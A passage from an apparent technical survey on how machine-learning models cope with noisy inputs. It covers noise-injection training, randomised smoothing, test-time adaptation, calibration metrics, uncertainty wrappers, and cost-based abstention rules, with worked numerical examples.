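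The same model shows that robustness to one kind of alteration can transfer poorly to another. Compared with training on clean tasks, training only on typing errors and changes of case raised its score on such errors from 14.3 to 15.6 percent, but lowered its score on synonyms and other word changes from 18.4 to 15.2 percent. Training on a mixture of all the alterations gave scores of 16.6 and 18.5 percent, respectively. The test has only 161 problems, so each problem counts for 0.6 percentage points and the smaller differences mean little. Synonyms and changes of tense are also closer to rewording than to noise, because they do not corrupt the text.

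Liu and colleagues found the best balance between robustness and accuracy when 50 to 70 percent of the training tasks were altered. Smaller shares made little difference to robustness, and shares of 90 percent or more reduced accuracy too much. Doubling the amount of training data helped four of the six models, while tripling it mostly gave no further improvement. No setting was best for every model, so finding a good one takes a lot of compute. The study required 198 fine-tuned models.

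### Image models trained on large collections

Developers can train on a dataset large and varied enough to contain plenty of natural noise, so they don't have to choose which noise to add. Photographs from the internet, for example, include dark, blurred and heavily compressed ones. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its image model, trained without human labels, was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models compared. The model did better than others trained on enormous labelled collections, so labels do not seem essential for this kind of robustness.

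Scale has not eliminated the problem. *SwordBench* finds that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, visibly loses accuracy from severity 3 for Gaussian noise and from severity 4 for shot noise. Only these two corruptions had a consistent effect across versions of the image encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into numbers, so an operator can't assume that a figure for one CLIP model holds for another.

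*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews several comparisons that support this caution. One tested models that answer questions about images on 14 corruptions and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. Another compared 84 CLIP models and found that the encoder's design strongly affected sensitivity to blur, and that fine-tuning can weaken a model's reliance on shape. This matters because blur removes fine texture first, so a model that recognises a cat by its fur will lose more accuracy than one that recognises it by its outline.

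A third result is that CLIP's features for different images move closer together as corruption gets worse, both within a class and between classes. This makes it harder for the model to tell a cat from a dog. In the worst case, the features lose information that is still in the picture, and retraining only the output layer would not recover it.

Saxena and colleagues found that vision-language models are highly sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling, which recalculates an image's pixels to resize it. They link this sensitivity to encoders that divide an image into small square patches. In *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025), JPEG compression and motion blur sharply reduced the performance of all the models, and larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. Compression is a particular concern in practice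 because apps often compress photographs before sending them.

The ranking of models by robustness can also change with the setting. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP with two similar models, SigLIP and ALIGN, in six fields, using corruptions chosen for each. CLIP was the most robust on average, but SigLIP lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy in medical diagnosis and in checking manufactured goods. On the task of recognising people, slight noise brought ALIGN's accuracy close to random guessing, while the other two remained robust.

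Benchmarks may disagree partly because of the questions they use. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that broad collections contain many questions whose answers hardly change under any corruption. Its test keeps the questions that are more sensitive to corruption and covers 13 models, 19 corruptions and five severities. This selection makes differences between models easier to detect but inflates the losses, so the results are better for choosing a model than for predicting its error rate in use.

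Developers can also change what the model learns from. *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a blurred version of the surroundings from each pixel. A pixel of brightness 100 becomes 20 where the blurred value is 80. If the whole area darkens by 30, the result is still 20, but if the brightness halves, it drops to 10.

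They trained five kinds of network to label every pixel as road, car and so on, using daytime street scenes converted in this way. On daytime scenes, these networks did about as well as ordinary ones. Ordinary networks did much worse at night, and the converted input reduced that drop in performance. This method is partly an input filter, but the network has to be trained on the filter's output, so an operator could not simply put the filter in front of an existing model.

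### Language models and typing errors

Language models learn from huge amounts of carelessly typed text, which is a natural form of noise injection. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested how well this protects them. They wrote a program that imitates human typing errors by hitting neighbouring keys, leaving letters out, adding extra ones and swapping letters typed with different hands. People judged its English errors natural in about 10 of 15 sentences, compared with about 5 of 15 for random errors.

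Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models on 12 languages. The table shows how much of its clean score each family lost when the program made about one error per ten words.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

The large Gemma model lost a smaller percentage of its score to noise than the small one, but about the same number of points. The percentages work out to a loss of about 2.4 points from a clean score of about 24 for the small model, and about 2.3 points from about 61 for the large one. Random guessing also limits how far a weak model's score can fall on multiple-choice questions. Qwen shows no steady benefit from size even in relative terms.

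The task mattered more, since this error rate hardly affected judgments of whether one sentence follows from another but did much more harm on arithmetic word problems. With four errors for every ten words, Gemma's score on those problems fell from around 48 to 33 percent. The program never altered numbers, so the test leaves out some of the most dangerous typing errors, such as a mistyped dose. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but didn't make the models more robust. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make them more robust either.

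Two results suggest that exposure to similar errors during training protects these models. One Gemma model solved 42.7 percent of the arithmetic problems when they contained realistic errors, but only 26.0 percent when they contained the same number of random ones. At the lower error rate, Gemma's score didn't fall in English, where training text is most plentiful, but it fell from 47.3 to 42.3 percent in Bengali. A hospital that tests a model in English may therefore overestimate how well it handles hurried typing in other languages.

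*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared 41 models that anyone can download. Each model sorted 500 requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. Typing errors lowered scores by far the most. Swapping neighbouring words lowered them by 2.2 points on average. Putting everything in lower case did not change any competitive model's score at all, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case.

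Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8 percent, but lost 11.7 points to typing errors. The closely related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness, and they recommend the second model where typing errors are common.

The recommendation is weaker than it looks, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 62.4 percent without typing errors, 9.4 points below the less robust model. With typing errors, it scored 61.1 percent and the less robust model 60.1 percent, a difference of five requests out of 500. The less robust model is therefore the better choice unless more than about 90 percent of requests contain errors like those in the test. Ganesh and colleagues also generated the errors only once, from a single random seed, and another seed could easily reverse a difference of five requests.

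Noise sometimes disturbs only the form of the answer. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a stray space after "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions, and Gemma3 1B's score fell from 43 percent to 0. Random guessing among five options would give 20 percent, so the model must have stopped producing answers in the expected form.

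The remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt lists the permitted answers, and at each step the software subtracts a penalty from the probability of every other output. Together, these two changes brought Gemma3 1B back to just over 40 percent. A larger model, Llama3.2 3B, had fallen from 62 to 34 percent and recovered to 56. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and a short list of possible answers, so it suits assigning an urgency label but not writing a medical note.

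### Voting over noisy copies

Noise injection improves average accuracy without guaranteeing anything about a particular input. Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee. Researchers developed it against deliberate attacks, and it works by adding noise while the model is in use:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
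3. Return the class with the most votes.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used for the valve sensor. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

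The formula is easiest to understand with two classes and a flat boundary between them. If the input is at distance d from the boundary, the noise leaves it on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ). This probability is pA, so d = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula's value for R. A flat boundary is the worst case. With any other boundary that gives the same pA, the input can move at least as far before the smoothed model's prediction changes.

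For a deployed system, the guarantee means that if noise has moved the input by less than 0.64, the vote is the same as it would have been for the clean input. The vote could still be wrong for both inputs. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a single run of the same classifier.

The distance is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, which makes 0.64 very small for a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, changing all of them by about 0.0017 moves the image by the full radius. That is less than half of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Fog, blur or a darker room changes an image much more, so the guarantee does not cover most natural noise. It is more useful for a device with a few sensors.

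The vote also takes a lot of computation, because pA has to be estimated from the copies. If all 100 of 100 copies agree, the 99.9 percent confidence lower bound on pA is only 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.9. Raising σ can also enlarge the radius, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier copies, in which fine details disappear. The classifier usually needs noise injection during training, or the votes will be too evenly split for any guarantee.

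Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier. The software adds noise to each copy of the input, runs a denoiser on it and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as one function, and the formula does not depend on how that function works. An operator can therefore use this method with a rented model that returns only class labels, though a thousand copies require a thousand paid requests for each decision. If the denoiser adds or removes details, the votes become more divided and the guaranteed radius shrinks. Developers can train the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answers as well as the pixels.

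### Adapting while in use

A model can also adapt to noise during deployment. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation so that later layers receive values in the range they were trained on. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training data, but if noise makes them wrong for new inputs, software can re-estimate them from those inputs.

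Suppose a feature had mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in training, and poor light halves every value. A value that would have been 12 in good light, one standard deviation above the mean, is now 6. With the training mean and standard deviation, the layer converts it to (6 − 10)/2 = −2, an unusually low input for the rest of the network. With the new mean of 5 and standard deviation of 1, it becomes (6 − 5)/1 = 1, the same as in good light. Updating the mean and standard deviation requires no labels or retraining.

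Small batches make the new estimates unreliable. If each image contributes one value, a mean estimated from 100 images is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, and one estimated from four images by half. With a single image, the mean equals the value itself, so the layer always outputs zero. Averaging over many positions in each image helps less than averaging over the same number of separate images, because neighbouring positions look alike. A common compromise is to mix the old and new estimates, but this also weakens the protection. If the old mean counts for 80 percent, the mean in the example moves only from 10 to 9.

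Mixing conditions within a batch causes a different problem. If half the batch comes from a well-lit camera and half from a dark one, the estimated mean is 7.5, which suits neither. A batch can also be unusual for reasons other than noise. If a feature is high for dogs and every picture in the batch shows a dog, subtracting the batch mean removes the evidence that they are dogs. Estimating the mean separately for each camera would fix the mixed-camera batch but not the all-dog batch.

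Another method, entropy minimisation, slightly changes some of the model's weights after each batch to lower the average entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. The method usually changes only the few weights that scale and shift the normalised features. The idea is that a good classifier is confident in most of its predictions, so making the model more confident should also bring it closer to its normal behaviour.

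Adjusting a model to lower the entropy of its predictions can make it confident in wrong answers. It can reach zero entropy, the minimum, by giving every input the same answer with complete certainty. Mistakes can also reinforce one another over a long run of difficult inputs. Engineers reduce these risks by skipping the least certain inputs and regularly restoring the original weights. The adjustment also raises confidence whether or not accuracy improves, which is a serious drawback if the operator uses confidence to decide when the model should abstain.

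Stracke and colleagues accept that adaptation is effective but note that it makes a system more complex and often remains sensitive when conditions differ from those its designers assumed. They give this as background to their argument for an alternative and do not measure it. Still, adaptation seems much safer for a fixed camera with large batches and slowly changing light than for a telephone service that receives one recording at a time from different callers. Adaptation also changes the model during use, so it is no longer exactly the model its developer tested. Many recent models have no stored averages to re-estimate, because they compute their normalisation separately for each input.

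### Carrying known input uncertainty through the network

Sometimes the system knows how noisy each input is. A manufacturer may state a sensor's precision, and Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues give the example of depth cameras, which are less precise for distant objects. The slope method that they tested uses the formula

output variance = J Σ Jᵀ

Here J lists the output's rate of change with respect to each input, Σ contains the inputs' variances and covariances, and Jᵀ is J written as a column.

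Suppose a model's output rises by 3 for each unit of the first input and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, and the input errors have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. If the errors are independent, the output variance is 9 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.61, so the standard deviation is about 0.78. If a shared vibration causes both errors, so that they always rise and fall together, their effects largely cancel and the standard deviation is 3 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1. Treating these errors as independent would overstate the output's standard deviation by a factor of almost eight.

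The slopes can also mislead, because they describe the network only at the reported input. Many networks contain units that output zero for any negative number and pass positive numbers unchanged. If such a unit receives −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, its slope is zero and the formula predicts no uncertainty. But the true input is positive 46 percent of the time, and the unit's average output is 0.35. Running the network on many randomly drawn inputs would capture this.

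Drawing random inputs takes a lot of computation when the system also estimates the model's own uncertainty. One way to estimate this uncertainty is with an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. With five networks and 100 random inputs, each prediction takes 500 runs, while the slope method takes about five runs plus the calculation of the slopes.

The slope method can also attribute uncertainty to the wrong source. When Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues tested it on an artificial problem, noisier inputs mainly raised its estimate of uncertainty about the model. A system that uses the split between sources to decide whether to replace a sensor or collect more training data could therefore make the wrong choice, even if the total uncertainty is about right.

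The formula is closely related to noise injection. If the noise in each input feature is independent and has the same variance σ², the output variance is σ² times the sum of the squared slopes, which is the penalty that noise injection adds during training. Training with noise makes this variance small on average, and propagation calculates how much remains for a particular input.

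## Estimating uncertainty when the input is noisy

The slope formula requires the variance of the noise in each input, which few systems have. Most must use only the input and the model to estimate how likely a prediction is to be wrong.

### Uncertain answers and uncertain models

A prediction has aleatoric uncertainty when the input does not fully determine the answer, as with the valve reading of 0.1, which left a 45 percent chance of error. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the model has not learned the case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes aleatoric uncertainty as the existence of many possible answers, and epistemic uncertainty as the existence of many possible models that fit the training data.

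More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty. It cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but a second sensor can.

Noise can raise both the uncertainty that comes from missing information and the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. In one of the textbook's examples, a system has to identify a person in a blurred photograph. It might be 99 percent confident about the hair colour, 39 percent about the eye colour and 10 percent about the shape of the ears. If the blur has removed the detail of the ears, no model can recover their shape. The photograph may also be unlike anything in the training data, so networks whose predictions agree on sharp faces may disagree on this one. Training on blurred faces would reduce that disagreement, but it would not recover the lost detail.

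Mucsányi and colleagues describe a way to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately when a network estimates distances from a photograph. Several versions of the network each output a distance and a variance. The average of the variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the distances estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three versions estimate that a car in fog is 20, 22 and 24 metres away, each with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The aleatoric variance is 9 and the epistemic variance is about 2.7. Their sum is about 11.7, so the total standard deviation is about 3.4 metres.

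This works only if the networks output a larger variance in fog, which they are unlikely to do if their training images were all clear. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate, and Mucsányi and colleagues call this an open research topic. In a test by Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, for example, noisier inputs mainly raised the estimate of uncertainty about the model. The total uncertainty is usually enough for deciding whether to trust a single prediction.

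### Why confidence can stay high

Suppose a developer trains a model on valve readings with σ = 0.5. The best model gives the probability that the valve is open as

1 / (1 + e^(−2x̃/σ²)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−8x̃))

For a reading of 0.5, the correct probability is 98 percent. If the sensor ages and σ rises to 1, the correct probability for the same reading drops to 73 percent. The model still outputs 98 percent, because a single reading of 0.5 doesn't show that the noise has increased.

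Over all readings, accuracy falls from 97.7 to 84.1 percent, while average confidence falls only from 97.7 to 95.8 percent. Confidence stays high partly because heavier noise produces more readings far from zero, where the model is most confident.

Training several networks would not solve this, because they would all learn roughly the same curve from the same readings and output 98 percent. Disagreement between networks can reveal an input unlike the training data, but 0.5 is an ordinary reading.

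### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions:

| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
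| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.055. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

Confidence estimates can have a low ECE without being useful. A classifier that is right 80 percent of the time can reach an ECE of zero by giving every prediction a confidence of 80 percent, which doesn't help anyone find the errors. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can also cancel out within a bin. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. If a system gives a prediction a 10 percent chance of being wrong, it scores 0.01 when the prediction is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a system gets the best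 expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

### The main estimators and their costs

Most classifiers already output a probability for each class, so using the highest one as the confidence requires no extra computation. Temperature scaling corrects these probabilities after training without changing the predicted class. It divides the scores from the network's last layer, one for each class, by a number T before converting them into probabilities. With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the higher probability is 98 percent at T = 1 and 88 percent at T = 2.

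Developers choose T on labelled validation examples, so the correction fits the noise in those examples. In the valve case, T = 4 would correct the model perfectly for σ = 1. But a developer who had only readings with σ = 0.5 would choose T = 1, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Using T = 4 on those readings would make the model far too underconfident.

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. If one network gives "dog" 95 percent and another gives it 45 percent, the average is 70 percent.

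Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. If developers leave it on during deployment, they can run the same input through a single network several times, get varied predictions and average them.

Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, propose an alternative in which each unit randomly switches between two ways of transforming its input instead of sometimes switching off. They timed these methods on CIFAR-10 with one Nvidia H100 processor:

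| Method | One round of training | Running the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 40 s | 2.8 s |
| Dropout, five passes | 41 s | 13.7 s |
| Random switching, five passes | 43 s | 14.2 s |
| Ensemble of five | 165 or 195 s | 13.3 s |

The paper gives both figures for the ensemble's training time. In use, the three methods take about the same time, nearly five times as long as a single network. The ensemble also has to store five networks, which may not fit on a small device. For random switching, going from one pass to five reduced the ECE on clean images from 0.026 to 0.009. Ten passes reduced it only to 0.007 and took almost twice as long as five.

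Language models need a different method because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Software can ask the same question several times with random sampling, group the answers by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. For example, if it asks ten times how long a patient's pain has lasted, and seven answers mean two hours, two mean two days and one gives no duration, the confidence is 70 percent. Like any other confidence figure, this needs calibrating against real errors. The method works with a rented model that returns only text, but it requires several answers instead of one and a way to decide which answers mean the same thing.

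Agreement among sampled answers also measures only the uncertainty that remains once the model has its input. In the clinical scribe example, the recogniser had transcribed "two hours" as "two days". A language model reading that transcript could give the wrong duration every time it was sampled. Sampling several transcripts from the recogniser would be more likely to expose the error.

### What happens as noise grows

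Ovadia and colleagues ran an early, large comparison of these estimators, using 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy and calibration got worse as corruption increased. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error on clean images, but the error rose significantly under heavier corruption. It was still much better than no correction, though ensembles and dropout tended to do better.

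Ensembles had the lowest calibration error under heavy corruption. Ovadia and colleagues checked whether this was because an ensemble has more capacity than one network. They widened the single networks, but this improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium to heavy corruption. Their main ensembles had ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit.

Sarhangzadeh and colleagues repeated part of this test with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

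| Images | Dropout | Ensemble of five | Random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.5%, 0.011 | 94.9%, 0.009 | 94.6%, 0.009 |
| Severity 1 | 83.0%, 0.015 | 85.0%, 0.042 | 84.0%, 0.040 |
| Severity 3 | 43.9%, 0.184 | 43.0%, 0.276 | 43.1%, 0.202 |
| Severity 5 | 17.2%, 0.263 | 15.9%, 0.266 | 17.0%, 0.162 |

All three methods were well calibrated on clean images but badly calibrated at severity 3 and above. At severity 3, the ensemble was right 43 percent of the time. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence was about 71 percent.

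At severity 5, the ensemble's accuracy had fallen to 16 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Its confidence had evidently fallen too, because its ECE was slightly lower than at severity 3. Random switching had the lowest ECE at severity 5, but it was still wrong on 83 percent of the images, so an operator would gain little from its better calibration.

The ensemble did not have the advantage here that it had in 2019. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, which covered many kinds of corruption and used larger ensembles. The new paper also tests a method it introduces and gives conflicting figures for how many times each network was trained, so small differences mean little. Two other methods fell below 30 percent accuracy at severity 1, while the three above stayed at 83 percent or more. One of those two hardly changes the trained network, so its low accuracy suggests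 a fault in the set-up.

Training on noisy images may help preserve calibration as well as accuracy. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tests models that find camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. Corruption raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of an existing model, SINet-v2, from 0.024 to 0.039. The ECE of Sayem's own model, which had trained on the same eight types of corruption, rose only from 0.029 to 0.035. This model also has an extra output that predicts its own error at each pixel. Removing the training terms for this output raised the ECE on corrupted images by 0.004, so training on corruption was not the only cause of the model's lower ECE on those images.

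### A wrapper that estimates errors from outside

The estimators above depend on the model whose errors they are supposed to predict. Michael Kläs, Lisa Jöckel and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, developed a separate component called an uncertainty wrapper, which treats the model as a black box. As Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) explain in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, building and using one involves these steps:

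1. Choose quality factors that affect the model's accuracy, such as rain, blur or distance, and a way to measure each. A rain sensor can measure rain, or a small network can detect it in the image.
2. Run the model on labelled examples and record which predictions are wrong.
3. Fit a decision tree that splits the examples by quality factor into groups, called leaves, with similar error rates. One leaf might hold images with heavy rain and a distant pedestrian.
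4. Send fresh labelled examples, representative of actual use, through the tree and count the errors in each leaf.
5. Give each leaf an upper bound on its error rate that holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 percent.
6. In use, measure the quality factors of the new input and look up the bound for its leaf.
7. Estimate the chance that the input is outside the model's intended scope, for example because the satellite position is in the wrong country, and combine it with the bound.

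The number of examples limits how low a bound can be. With a standard binomial bound at 99.9 percent confidence, a leaf with 200 examples and no errors gets

1 − 0.001^(1/200) = 3.4 percent

With 2,000 examples and no errors, the bound is 0.35 percent. A wrapper with many small leaves can therefore describe conditions in detail but can't assign a very low error bound to any of them.

A cautious way to combine the bound with the scope check is to count every input outside the scope as an error. If the bound is 5 percent and the chance of being outside the scope is 2 percent, the combined uncertainty is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9 percent.

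An operator can build a wrapper around a rented model because the wrapper requires only inputs, predictions and correct answers. Looking up a leaf takes a few comparisons, so most of the wrapper's work at run time is measuring the quality factors. An engineer can also read the tree and check whether its splits make sense.

The wrapper's main weakness is that it cannot account for a problem that none of its factors measures. If no factor measures dirt on the lens, a dirty lens does not change the bound. Two images in the same leaf also get the same estimate, even if one is much harder to classify.

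The tree's sharp boundaries also mean that a small change in the input can change the bound a lot. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. If the tree splits at 15, this change or noise in the distance measurement can move the case to a leaf with a very different bound. They tested five smoother alternatives with simulated street scenes. All five softened the jumps, but they were harder to interpret and took more computation. Random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising on the Brier score.

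The model's own answer can also help estimate uncertainty. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes a wrapper for a model that identifies cell types. One version uses separate trees for cells that the model assigns to the target type and those it does not, since the two groups may have different error rates.

### Successive images of a traffic sign

A car photographs the same traffic sign many times as it approaches. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues used these repeated images to improve both the prediction and the estimate of its uncertainty. They added rain, darkness, haze, dirt, motion blur and other defects to 1,307 series of German traffic sign images, based partly on historical weather data. After each image, the system took a majority vote over its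 predictions so far.

On series of ten images, voting reduced the average error rate from 7.89 to 5.57 percent. The error rate after the tenth image was 3.69 percent, though part of that drop occurs because the sign looks larger as the car gets closer.

The vote needs its own uncertainty estimate. A dirty lens can cause the same mistake in every image, so the errors may not be independent, and multiplying the estimates for the individual images can be misleading. For two images that each have a 10 percent chance of error, multiplying gives 1 percent, which is too low if the errors share a cause.

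Groß and colleagues instead gave the wrapper four more factors: the share of predictions that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of distinct predictions, and the summed certainty of the agreeing predictions. The table compares ways of estimating the uncertainty of the vote. The first row is calculated from the average error rate.

| Estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5.57 percent for every case | 0.0526 |
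| Wrapper's estimate for the latest image | 0.0498 |
| Product of the estimates so far | 0.0490 |
| Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 |
| Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 |
| Wrapper with the four extra factors | 0.0356 |

Taking the highest uncertainty estimate is so cautious that it does worse than giving every case the same estimate. Multiplying the estimates gives a reasonable Brier score but is overconfident at almost every level, which is dangerous in a car. The extended wrapper improved on the constant estimate by about a third, and the other methods by less than a tenth. Two of the added factors, the share of predictions that agree and the summed certainty, were enough to match the extended wrapper's score.

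The extended wrapper could limit the error rate to 0.72 percent in 65.9 percent of cases, with 99.9 percent confidence. This limit was less than half the lowest one the ordinary wrapper achieved on single images, and it covered almost twice as many cases.

These bounds may be too optimistic. The calibration data contained many degraded versions of only 392 original series, so a binomial bound that treats each image as independent would overstate the evidence. The weather and road conditions in the calibration and test images also came from the same pool of settings. Every image was within the intended scope, so Groß and colleagues left out the scope check.

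### An alarm for a driving model

Some models produce an explanation along with their prediction, and a change in the explanation might reveal that noise has disturbed the model. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested this with Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model. The model uses camera images and the car's recent movement to plan a path for the next 6.4 seconds and write a short reason for it, such as keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead.

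One study ran a driving model on 1,996 scenes, first clean and then with noise, fog or a change in brightness. An alarm went off if any word of the model's explanation changed. A case counted as unsafe if the planned path differed from the clean one by more than 5 metres. The paths differed by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

The alarm's quality was measured by its false-alarm rate (the share of safe cases in which it went off) and its AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The alarm score used for the AUROC was how much the wording changed.

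| Condition | Unsafe cases | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise (σ = 10) | 18.8% | 0.873 | 0.041 | 78.7% |
| Moderate noise (σ = 30) | 48.5% | 0.744 | 0.113 | 60.1% |
| Heavy noise (σ = 50) | 61.0% | 0.717 | 0.189 | 62.4% |
| Severe noise (σ = 70) | 70.6% | 0.681 | 0.271 | 63.3% |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 0.864 | 0.037 | 76.5% |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 0.749 | 0.102 | 60.0% |

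The alarm worked well under mild noise and light fog but much less well on badly degraded images. Under severe noise, it missed more than a third of the unsafe cases. Priyadershi and Frtunikj emphasise that at least 79 percent of alarms were correct in every condition. Under severe noise, however, an alarm that went off at random would have been correct 71 percent of the time, because most cases were unsafe.

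The label "unsafe" is also loose. If the paper's formula is taken literally, the 5 metres are the square root of the summed squared differences over the path's 64 points, so shifting every point by about 0.6 metres would be enough to make a path "unsafe". The model's average error against the path the car actually drove rose only from 2.00 metres on clean images to 2.30 metres under severe noise.

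In its explanations, the model stated that the lane ahead was clear with essentially the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted, so the wording did not reveal the noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that under severe noise the model mostly reuses familiar phrases and relies little on the images, which would also explain why some explanations stayed the same while the path changed.

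Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tried six simple filters, including median filters. None significantly reduced the average change in the path. The filters reduced the change by 9.8 metres in the worst-affected cases but increased it by 7.9 metres in the mildly affected ones, so they advise against filtering every image. Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean. If they grouped the cases by how far the path had moved without a filter, the largest changes would tend to shrink and the smallest to grow after almost any alteration of the image.

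A car on the road could not use this alarm, because it has no clean version of the foggy image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest two untested substitutes. One would compare explanations from successive images and look for a sudden change that the scene does not justify. The other would train a small classifier on the paired clean and noisy runs to predict large path changes from the explanation alone. Both would also need a faster model. In their tests, the model took 8 to 15 seconds per scene on an Nvidia A100 processor, so its explanation would arrive after the 6.4 seconds that the planned path covers.

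## Acting on uncertainty: abstention, fallback and risk limits

Once a system has estimated how likely a prediction is to be wrong, it still needs a rule for whether to act on it. Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction costs L and abstaining costs c. If the prediction is wrong with probability p, acting costs pL on average, so abstaining is cheaper when

p > c / L

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, sets the chance of error above which a system should abstain. If an error is ten times as bad as abstaining, the system should abstain whenever the chance of error is above 10 percent.

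The penalty for abstaining can vary from case to case, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) defines it as a function of the input. For example, slight uncertainty can justify retaking a patient's photograph while they are still at the camera, but perhaps not after they have gone home.

### Chow's rule for the valve sensor

When σ = 1, the chance of error given a reading x̃ is 1/(1 + e^(2|x̃|)). This equals 10 percent when |x̃| is (ln 9)/2, or about 1.10. The table shows the results for other thresholds, assuming a loss of 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error.

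| Abstain when the reading is closer to zero than | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answer) | 100% | 15.9% | 1.59 |
| 0.27 | 87% | 11.7% | 1.15 |
| 0.50 | 76% | 8.8% | 0.91 |
| 1.10 | 48% | 3.7% | 0.70 |
| 1.50 | 31% | 2.0% | 0.75 |
| 2.00 | 16% | 0.8% | 0.85 |

The best threshold cuts the loss by more than half, but the sensor then answers less than half the time. Raising the threshold beyond that point increases the loss again. Going from 1.10 to 1.50, for example, makes the sensor abstain on another 16 readings in 100 and prevents only 1.2 errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns for Chow's rule in general.

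Often one kind of error is worse than the other. If the penalty for wrongly reporting an open valve as closed is 50 instead of 10, the sensor should report "closed" only when the chance that the valve is open is below 2 percent, which requires a reading below −1.95. It can still report "open" for readings above 1.10.

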